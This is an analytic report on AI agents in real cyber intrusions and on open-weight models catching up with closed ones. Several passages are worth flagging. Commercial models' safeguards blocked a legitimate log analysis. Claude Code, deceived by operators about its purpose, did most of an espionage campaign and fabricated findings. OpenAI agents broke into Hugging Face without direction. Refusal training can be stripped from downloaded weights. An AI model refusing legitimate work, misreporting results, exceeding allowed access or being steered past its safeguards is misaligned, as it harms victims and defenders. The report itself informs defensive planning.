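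When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' logs, which held more than 17,000 events, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It advises other defenders to choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need one.

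## Reported use by criminals and states

The public learns about deliberate attacks, as opposed to accidents in testing, from the developer whose model the attacker used, from the victim, or from a government agency that has talked to victims. The developer can judge whether the attacker or the agent made the decisions because it can read the attacker's instructions and the agent's replies, while a victim sees only what reached its network.

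### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), one of the most detailed accounts, describes a group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

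Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators picked the targets and approved three kinds of step: moving from surveying a target to exploiting it, using stolen credentials to get further into the network, and choosing which data to take. Between approvals, the model surveyed networks, found and exploited weaknesses, worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

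Anthropic also gives two examples of how much human time the work took. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. A target that went through both stages would have taken 7 to 30 minutes of human attention, so one operator could handle between 80 and 340 in a 40-hour week. The testers in Yu and colleagues' study stepped in every eight or nine minutes.

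The operators' real workload was surely heavier, because those minutes leave out choosing targets, building the software around the model and checking what it reported. The checking mattered a lot because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Passing on invented intelligence leaves a spy worse off than finding nothing, and an agent can't check whether a document is secret as easily as it can test a password.

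It is uncertain how much of this obstacle remains. The group used models from 2025, and no model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. If the same operators could get access to a late-2026 model, they would probably get fewer false reports and more successful intrusions.

Security researchers rightly criticised the report for its thin technical evidence. Anthropic names no victims, gives no grounds for blaming China, and lists no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own logs. It bases its 80–90% figure on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which at times came at several operations per second. That is too fast for a human but not for ordinary scanning software, so the speed proves that the requests were automated but doesn't show who decided what to do next. Anthropic's best evidence is presumably its record of what the operators asked for and how Claude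 responded, which outsiders can't read.

Anthropic had reasons both to play down the incident and to exaggerate it. It had to admit that the operators had deceived its model about the purpose of the work, and that its safeguards took time to catch them. But it also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends to security teams. The embarrassing details, including the model's fabrications, are therefore easier to believe than the claims about historic firsts.

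Even after generous allowance for all this, the campaign counts as agentic intrusion. The agent chose and carried out most of the steps between approvals, mostly with standard, openly available security tools. But humans directed it and made the decisions where a mistake would have harmed them most.

### From record patching to a "marked rise"

Models improved greatly over the following year, but reported attacks did not keep pace at first. On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. It was then reasonable to argue that AI had led to far more patches than attacks.

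The evidence had changed two months later, when the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This need not conflict with what Martin wrote, because the rise may have started at about that time and attacks usually come to light weeks after they happen.

The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the misuse of what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These are scaffolds designed for red teams, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, the agency thinks the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The advantage is that an agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns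 immediately from each failure and costs little to run.

Exhaustive search matters because many organisations have in effect relied on attackers being too busy to look everywhere. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) relays that some of these attacks caused downtime and that others left the attacker with a foothold, which an agent or a human could use later. So some of these agents may have done only the first half of an intrusion. An agent that gains access for a human attacker is a real danger, but it needs much less skill than one that could complete AISI's ranges.

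"Marked rise" is also vague, since it could describe an increase from 5 incidents to 20 or from 500 to 700. The closest thing to a count comes from companies that help victims after a break-in, which told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). If AI caused all of the increase and no other breaches, it would account for between 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3) and 50% (1 ÷ 2) of current breaches. Its true share could be smaller, because attacks can increase for other reasons, or larger, because attackers may have used agents for some intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand. These companies see only the victims who hire them, and they gain business when people are worried.

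### Banks in South Korea

The first cluster of attacks to get wide attention hit South Korean banks and came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, the attackers had reportedly exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The regulator later counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records, which included names, contact details and national identity numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

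The losses were very uneven. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Getting into a bank does not guarantee getting something valuable out of it, and a headline count of 16 firms does not distinguish a breach of 89 customers from one of 25,000.

President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and the regulator called them suspected agent attacks. Investigators had found traces of an AI tool but had not identified the attacker. Such traces are good evidence that somebody ran the tool, but they don't show how often a person stepped in or whether the tool did the damage in every case.

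A campaign against so many firms within about two weeks looks like the work of an attacker who had a list of targets and could go through it with little effort. Not all the targets were hard ones. Regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms by 8 October and found security deficiencies at 130, nearly one in four. That fits the NCSC's view that the attacks exploit familiar neglect, even in an industry that spends heavily on security.

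### The European Commission

The European Commission is one of the few victims to confirm publicly that an attacker used AI against it. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October. On 19 November, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "this was done with AI tools", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

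Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the incident disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. Regnier knew of no ransom demand. He said investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole". That wording does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission did notify some affected individuals.

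The Commission caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. Martin reported that the NCSC's Dave Chismon raised this problem in September, arguing that defenders act on the live system they are trying to protect, and that a board would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same. An attacker can therefore cause harm just by looking dangerous enough to prompt a disruptive response. It is unclear from the accounts of the Commission attack how much of the ten days' disruption came from the intruder and how much from the response.

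Regnier declined to name the attacker or the tool, estimate the attack's scale or say whether it was over, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). An unnamed EU official told Politico that the cybersecurity service for EU institutions had identified the tool. Nothing the Commission has published shows what the agent did without help, although Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which sounds like a claim of autonomy.

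The Commission had disclosed two other cyber incidents earlier in the year, and officials have not linked them to this one. Intruders reached the Commission three times in a year, and AI isn't needed to explain why it is a target.

### The American alerts

On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using a publicly available AI tool against organisations around the world. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) lists the industries that attackers had targeted with it since August, including finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. In some intrusions, attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

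The FBI's figure is shorter than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took more than five hours from a start inside the network. This doesn't show that criminals have better agents than those AISI tested, because the figure describes the fastest cases against the easiest victims and stops at privileged access, which attackers may gain well before they reach their goal. But the speed matters for defence. If a defender has a 5% chance of removing an intruder each hour, as in the earlier illustration, an intruder who needs three hours gets through 86% of the time. At 20% an hour, the intruder still gets through about half the time.

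The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and essential services, followed with its own alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA agrees with the NCSC that attackers' tactics and the weaknesses they exploit have not changed. It finds that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more varied attack paths against each. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

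The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks", with campaigns since at least October that have reached government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order tells US agencies to use the term.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

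Technology companies have added more specific claims about states. Greig reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using one of the frameworks, and that Google has seen another in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Amazon says Chinese hackers used a framework while breaching several Asian universities and allegedly found a zero-day with it. If that is right, it is an exception to the NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting nothing new, but it does not contradict that finding, which described only incidents the NCSC had seen itself. A single alleged case is weak evidence, but it deserves attention because basic security measures offer less protection against unknown flaws.

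The warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the agencies issuing them share information and cite one another. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and Canada has issued one too. Canada's cyber centre also contributed to CISA's alert, which links to those from the FBI, Canada and the NCSC. Canadian officials describe attackers gaining privileged access in under three hours, but these may be the FBI's cases or separate ones. Several agencies with access to victims agree that the attacks are real, fast and reliant on known weaknesses, but none of their published figures would allow an outsider to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

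### Telling agents from other causes

When alarm is widespread, people are quick to blame AI for whatever goes wrong. An FBI official told ABC News that four failures in the week of the FBI's first alert did not appear to be connected to the AI tool: trouble with an internal network at the National Security Agency, banking outages at JPMorgan Chase, a Microsoft Outlook failure, and a faulty upgrade that grounded flights across the United States. Greig's article on the CISA alert mentions recent breaches at nine US government bodies. Some of them may have involved agents, but their mention in the same article isn't evidence that they did.

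Even the victim of an attack often can't tell whether an agent carried it out, because logs record the requests a system received, but not who or what wrote them. A request from an agent can be identical to one from a person or a script, so investigators look for patterns. The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials as common signs of an agent. Adjusting after a failure is stronger evidence than speed because a simple script repeats itself, although a well-written script or a person with a good set of scripts can adjust too.

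Signs like these can mislead even when they are fairly accurate. Suppose that agents carry out 100 of every 1,000 attacks, and that the signs appear in 90% of those attacks and 20% of the rest. Investigators would see the signs in 90 attacks by agents and 180 others, so two-thirds of the attacks they labelled as AI would not have been carried out by agents.

Some tools leave identifying labels, which make attribution much more certain. This is probably why so many public cases involve the same few frameworks. But the FBI cautions that attackers may alter or fake these labels, and an attacker who builds a private scaffold will leave none that investigators recognise. Labels also don't show how closely a person supervised the tool. A framework may be designed to run with little human input once given a goal, but its user can still watch every step and take over.

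Investigators can answer more of these questions from a developer's records than from a victim's logs, because the developer's records include the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's account, despite its gaps, therefore provides more evidence about autonomy than any of the 2026 alerts. As attackers move to open-weight models, which leave no such records with a developer, this evidence will cover fewer of the attacks.

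### Noise, alarm and silence

Public cases are a biased sample because an intrusion that goes unnoticed, as some of the accidental ones did, appears in no report. The NCSC finds current agents noisy, but it can only judge the ones that somebody detected. The published cases would therefore suggest that agents are noisy even if many were quiet.

Companies that report AI-driven attacks may have a commercial reason to overstate AI's role. Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell AI, security services or both, and companies that respond to incidents earn more when customers are frightened. Victims may also prefer to blame a new technology than admit they hadn't updated an old server. These incentives don't make the reports false, but the claim that an attack was "AI-driven" needs more evidence than the claim that a breach occurred, and in most of these cases it has less.

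An unknown number of attacks go unreported. The Commission took four weeks to confirm the attack it had detected, and did so only after Politico reported it. Regnier denied hiding anything and said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective, a reasonable argument that also suits the Commission. In the United States, many victims contact the FBI only after an attack, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026). The bureau is running a campaign until 1 March, partly to get victims to make contact sooner. If the campaign works, the number of recorded attacks will rise this winter even if the actual number does not.

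Noise and silence lead to undercounting, commercial interest and loose labelling lead to overcounting, and the net effect can't be calculated. The agencies agree that attacks have increased, though the size of the increase is close to unknown. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they have seen victims' systems and because they also stress that the methods are old, which makes the threat sound less dramatic.

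### Directed agents, lone agents and ordinary automation

The cases differ a good deal in what they show about who was in charge.

| Case | Basis for saying AI was involved | Known human part | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Developer's records, mostly unpublished | Picked targets and approved key steps | Human-directed agents |
| South Korean banks | Traces of an AI tool | Unknown | Agents, with an unknown degree of direction |
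| European Commission | Victim's statement | Unknown | Agents, with an unknown degree of direction |
| Incidents behind the NCSC, FBI and CISA alerts | Agencies' investigations | Set the goals, and may have taken over after the first foothold | Agents with light direction, mixed with some ordinary automation |

None of these accounts documents a deliberate attack in which a lone agent went from a goal to serious harm without human help. The closest match is the accident at Hugging Face, where nobody was directing the agents. Since agents have done this by accident, the lack of a deliberate case probably reflects incomplete reporting, limited access to the best models and attackers' caution more than any technical barrier. Spies have good reason to approve each important step themselves, because an agent's mistake could expose an operation that took months to prepare. Criminals with thousands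 of targets have much less to lose and will probably stop checking each step before spies do.

Some of the autumn's attacks were probably ordinary automation, since criminals have scanned the internet with scripts for decades, but that doesn't explain all of them. The agencies describe software that changes its approach after a failure and links several weaknesses into a path to privileged access within hours. Older scanners left that work to people. Anthropic described much the same behaviour a year earlier, from the developer's side.

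There is therefore good evidence that attackers use agents under human direction, but weak evidence that agents carry out intrusions on their own. Most of this evidence concerns organisations with familiar, fixable weaknesses. The alerts contain little information about failed attempts, so they can't show how agents perform against an up-to-date, closely monitored network. For organisations with those weaknesses, human approval of an attack makes little practical difference, because ten minutes of review doesn't slow a three-hour intrusion enough to help the defender and leaves the attacker time for dozens of other targets that week.

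## Who can obtain the capability, and at what price

The agents in the autumn's attacks mostly ran on cheap open-weight models or on resold access to commercial ones. The models that solved Zero Energy belong to OpenAI, which decides who may use them and for what. An ordinary company is at risk from an agent only when attackers can obtain that agent and a break-in is worth more to them than the tokens cost. Most organisations therefore have some time to prepare between a capability being shown in the laboratory and attackers using it against them.

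### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 AISI measured the delay by finding the closed model that scored about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. It tested two open-weight models that looked likely to lead the field when they came out, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

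| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months is how far the better open model lags behind closed models. In earlier, unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens and using all 96 tasks did not change which closed models came closest to the open ones.

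AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stopped, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long operation. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

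Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed later that month. UK AISI and CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and finished once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, about five months older, had averaged 16, so K3 fits the July estimate. K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long operations, but recorded no verified success on the hardest set.

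The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Mythos 5, which AISI ran without safeguards, dates from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the scores.

| Range | What the agent faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
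|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with no login details; machines are up to date | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held", and Faisal puts it at about four and a half months. With so few attempts, either model could be noticeably better than the other. The single success on Doing Life Advanced still matters, because a model that anyone can download completed an attack starting from outside the network. The designers had made that possible by deliberately exposing a vulnerable website, and nobody was defending the network.

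### Why Epoch AI's estimate is longer

Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compares GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, with the closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Most of the benchmarks in that index test exploit-building, where K3 was furthest behind. AISI's narrow tasks cover a wider mix of skills, and an agent can do well on its ranges by chaining known weaknesses. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by only four months in general ability since January 2026, so they seem to trail by more in this specialty than elsewhere.

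Timing probably contributes too. AISI's July comparison matched open models with closed ones from before the April jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, the measured lag grows by a month every month until an open model catches up.

Some of the difference may also come from how each source counts the months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August. AISI counts from one release to the other, which could make the same gap up to two months shorter. The two estimates overlap, and 4 to 7 months is a fair summary of both.

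### What a run costs

AISI calculated that a 100-million-token range run would cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker could buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.

But none of these four models finished The Last Ones in AISI's published tests, so no cost per success can be calculated for them there. A lower price helps an attacker only on tasks the cheaper model can complete. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The cheaper model may be enough for an attacker who wants to exploit familiar weaknesses on neglected servers.

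K3.1 Pro finishes some ranges, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful attack, an average that excludes failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, each success cost $140 on Doing Life (10 × $42 ÷ 3) and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The true figures are probably higher, because a failing run can continue until it uses its whole budget of 200 million tokens.

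GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on the Zero Energy network, at a median cost of $168 per run. K3.1 Pro, the open model, could not break into that network at all, so it is worse value against hard targets. It still appeals to criminals because no provider can cut off their access.

Exploits cost more, at roughly $1,000 each in a controlled test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In that test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A criminal can use one exploit against many victims, so the price per victim could be tiny.

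Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the newer model has the same base. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 32-gigabyte graphics card holds. Most criminals would have to rent machines or use a hosting company, and the provider might notice them and cut them off. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's general performance within a year. If cyber skill follows the same pattern, attackers who want to run a model on their own hardware will wait longer than the 4 to 7 months, but not much longer.

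Prices will also fall. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell.

### What safeguards and restricted release achieve

A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, so every request passes through the developer's safeguards. The developer can also tighten the rules after release. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that it was banning all customers from using Claude for encryption-breaking work. Governments can also order a developer to restrict access, as the United States did in June when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models.

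Attackers can get around these measures, for example by buying resold accounts. The measures still make attackers' access less reliable and leave records that investigators can read later.

Almost none of these safeguards remain once someone downloads the model's weights. Refusal training does, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so there was little to reverse.

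Chinese developers have tried other restrictions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, but the model was generally available by late September. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This approach is more promising because every copy has the weaker skill. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on whole attacks in AISI's tests, but AISI did not test exploit-writing, so its result doesn't show whether the reduction worked.

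Restricting closed models gave defenders some useful time, even though open models caught up within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took roughly the view in June that such rapid catch-up makes restrictions pointless. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote in late September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", more than five months after its launch. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has its own restrictions to defend, though in this case they were conceding that the head start was over. How much those months helped depends on how much defenders repaired in that time, and most of the flaws that Project Glasswing found in open-source software were still unfixed in November.

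### Will the December results reach open models by mid-2027?

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Adding the 4-to-7-month lag between closed and open-weight models gives a date between April and July 2027. Martin quotes a less precise NCSC forecast that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". The mid-2027 estimate assumes that the lag stays about the same, that some laboratories keep publishing weights, and that those laboratories have enough computing power.

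The lag is the least certain of these. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. K3.1 Pro has since repeated it, at least on ranges with a planted route. But it failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, which requires original security research. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Open models seem to be weakest at writing exploits, so the jump to original research may take them longer than the last one did.

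Distillation, or training one model on another's output, may explain that weakness. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such copying would pass on little offensive skill, because Anthropic's classifiers block those requests. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow down the open ones. K3.1 Pro is some evidence that this barrier won't last. Moonshot attributes the model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, so a laboratory with the chips may be able to train the skill itself.

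Developers will probably keep releasing open-weight models, at least for the next year. The caution of Z.ai and Moonshot suggests that either might one day withhold a model, and the Chinese government could order them to. But attackers need only one good model, so all the leading developers would have to stop releasing them to keep new ones out of attackers' hands. Models already published will stay in circulation regardless.

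Computing power is a more serious constraint. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese laboratories have partly made up the difference by renting foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times (November 2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Smugglers have evaded chip controls before. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

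Suppose the controls work and Moonshot is the only developer still publishing strong models. If it releases one a year, each five months behind the closed frontier at release, the best published model will be 17 months behind just before the next one comes out.

| Lag | Open models match the December 2026 results in |
|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2027 |
| 7 months | July 2027 |
| 10 months, the longest AISI measured in 2025 | October 2027 |
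| 17 months, with yearly releases | May 2028 |

Mid-2027 is a reasonable guess for when open models will match the Astra models on ordinary company networks, but it is probably a little early for open models that can solve Zero Energy. The exact month matters less to a security team's decision than the argument over the premises suggests. For a plan that runs to December 2028, the capability would arrive too late only if the lag reached 24 months, more than double the longest AISI has measured.

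## Official assessments and how they have fared

The prediction that open-weight models will catch up during 2027 rests partly on judgement. The NCSC has published assessments of AI and cyber attacks since January 2024. Outsiders can't inspect much of the evidence behind them, but they can compare the agency's earlier forecasts with what happened to get some idea of how far to trust the newer ones.

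### How the NCSC reaches a judgement

The NCSC's assessment team draws a few key judgements from classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Tech Monitor reported that when the agency published its May 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. Readers can't tell which of the assessment's judgements depend on secret reporting and which on published research.

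The team expresses likelihood in the terms of a "probability yardstick" that analysts use across the British government. Each term stands for a range of probabilities. The examples below come from the May 2025 assessment, the November 2026 annual review and a June 2026 lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises. (RUSI is the defence think tank that hosted the lecture.)

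| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences fail to keep up |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers use AI to exploit old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028 |
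| Highly likely | 80–90% | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involves AI-powered malware by 2028 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027 |

"Unlikely" therefore means roughly one chance in three or four. The 2025 forecast still gave security teams reason to prepare for automated attacks, since most organisations prepare for fires and floods that are far less probable.

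Press releases and news headlines also tend to leave out the probabilities. The annual review puts the chance of the ransomware attack at 80–90%, but the headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Straits Times ran a Reuters story under a similar headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

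### The forecasts to 2027 and 2028

The NCSC published a successor to the 2025 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026. The agency's annual review, published the same month, contains its most widely reported forecasts to 2028. Horne's lecture and a December blog post give others.

| Subject | May 2025 assessment | NCSC statements in 2026 | Record of the 2025 forecast so far |
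|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attacks | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | The latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks | Too cautious about capability; no documented deliberate attack |
| Known vulnerabilities | More exploitation almost certain | Exploitation at scale across critical infrastructure likely by 2028 | Right, though easy to predict |
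| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Already down to days; almost certain to fall further | Patch internet-facing systems within hours | Probably right |
| Critical infrastructure | Greater threat highly likely | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack highly likely by 2028 | Too vague to score |

The NCSC's forecast about known vulnerabilities has come true in that the autumn's attackers mostly used them, and several agencies say such attacks have increased. But attackers were already exploiting unpatched systems in large numbers in 2025, so the NCSC deserves only a little credit for predicting an increase.

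The NCSC deserves more credit for a less obvious prediction. It said skilled criminals were highly likely to concentrate on getting around the safeguards of available models and adapting commercial penetration-testing tools, which they would then offer to others as a service. The red-team frameworks used in this autumn's attacks largely match that prediction. The NCSC also said skilled attackers were highly likely to use AI by 2027 both to avoid detection and to work at greater scale. They now work at greater scale, but the agency still finds most of the activity noisy.

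The time from disclosure to exploitation is how long defenders have between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, agrees that AI is shortening this time. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours implies the same, but advice is not a measurement. Testing the claim would require comparing the typical delay for flaws published in 2025 with that for flaws published in 2026. For some software the delay could even become negative, meaning that attacks begin before the flaw is published. GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, and patching faster does not help against such exploits.

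Nobody can score the 2025 forecast about infrastructure because a "threat" is not a specific event. The new forecast is easier to score because it predicts an attack, but "AI-powered malware" could mean either a program that queries a language model while it runs or one that a criminal wrote with a model's help. In May 2025 the NCSC already considered it almost certain that attackers were using AI to write basic malware, so under the second, looser meaning, the predicted attack may already have happened without anyone recognising it. Under either meaning, a human could carry out the whole intrusion and use the malware only at the end, so the forecast could come true without any agentic intrusion.

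It is also less bold than it sounds. RUSI reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them linked to states. At that rate there would be about 400 in two years. If each had only a 0.5% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be 87% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰), which is within the "highly likely" range. (Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives a much shorter period for the same incidents and attributes all of them to states. RUSI hosted the lecture, so its version is probably the right one.)

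In June, Horne called exploitation at scale across many systems "likely". In November, the review used "highly likely" for a forecast that a single ransomware attack would fulfil. The stronger wording therefore doesn't show that the NCSC became more confident over the summer.

### The forecast about autonomy

The most important forecast for agentic intrusion came from the NCSC, which judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. It added, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

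For a few months the evidence supported the NCSC's forecast. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign approved each important step, and Claude's fabricated findings suggested that this oversight was sensible. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a chain of previously unknown flaws and gained administrator access with nobody directing them. The intrusion was automated, end to end and advanced by any reasonable standard. The NCSC could fairly reply that it was forecasting what attackers would do, and that OpenAI never intended an attack. No public account documents a deliberate attack of this kind, and if "to 2027" includes the whole of that year, the forecast period has another year to run.

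Still, the claim that a skilled person would need to stay involved was about what the technology could do, and it was wrong within 14 months. The forecast that gave a 30% probability held up better, because a single event happening despite a 30% forecast is weak evidence of bad judgement. If a rival forecaster had given the same event a 60% chance, its occurrence would favour the rival by only two to one.

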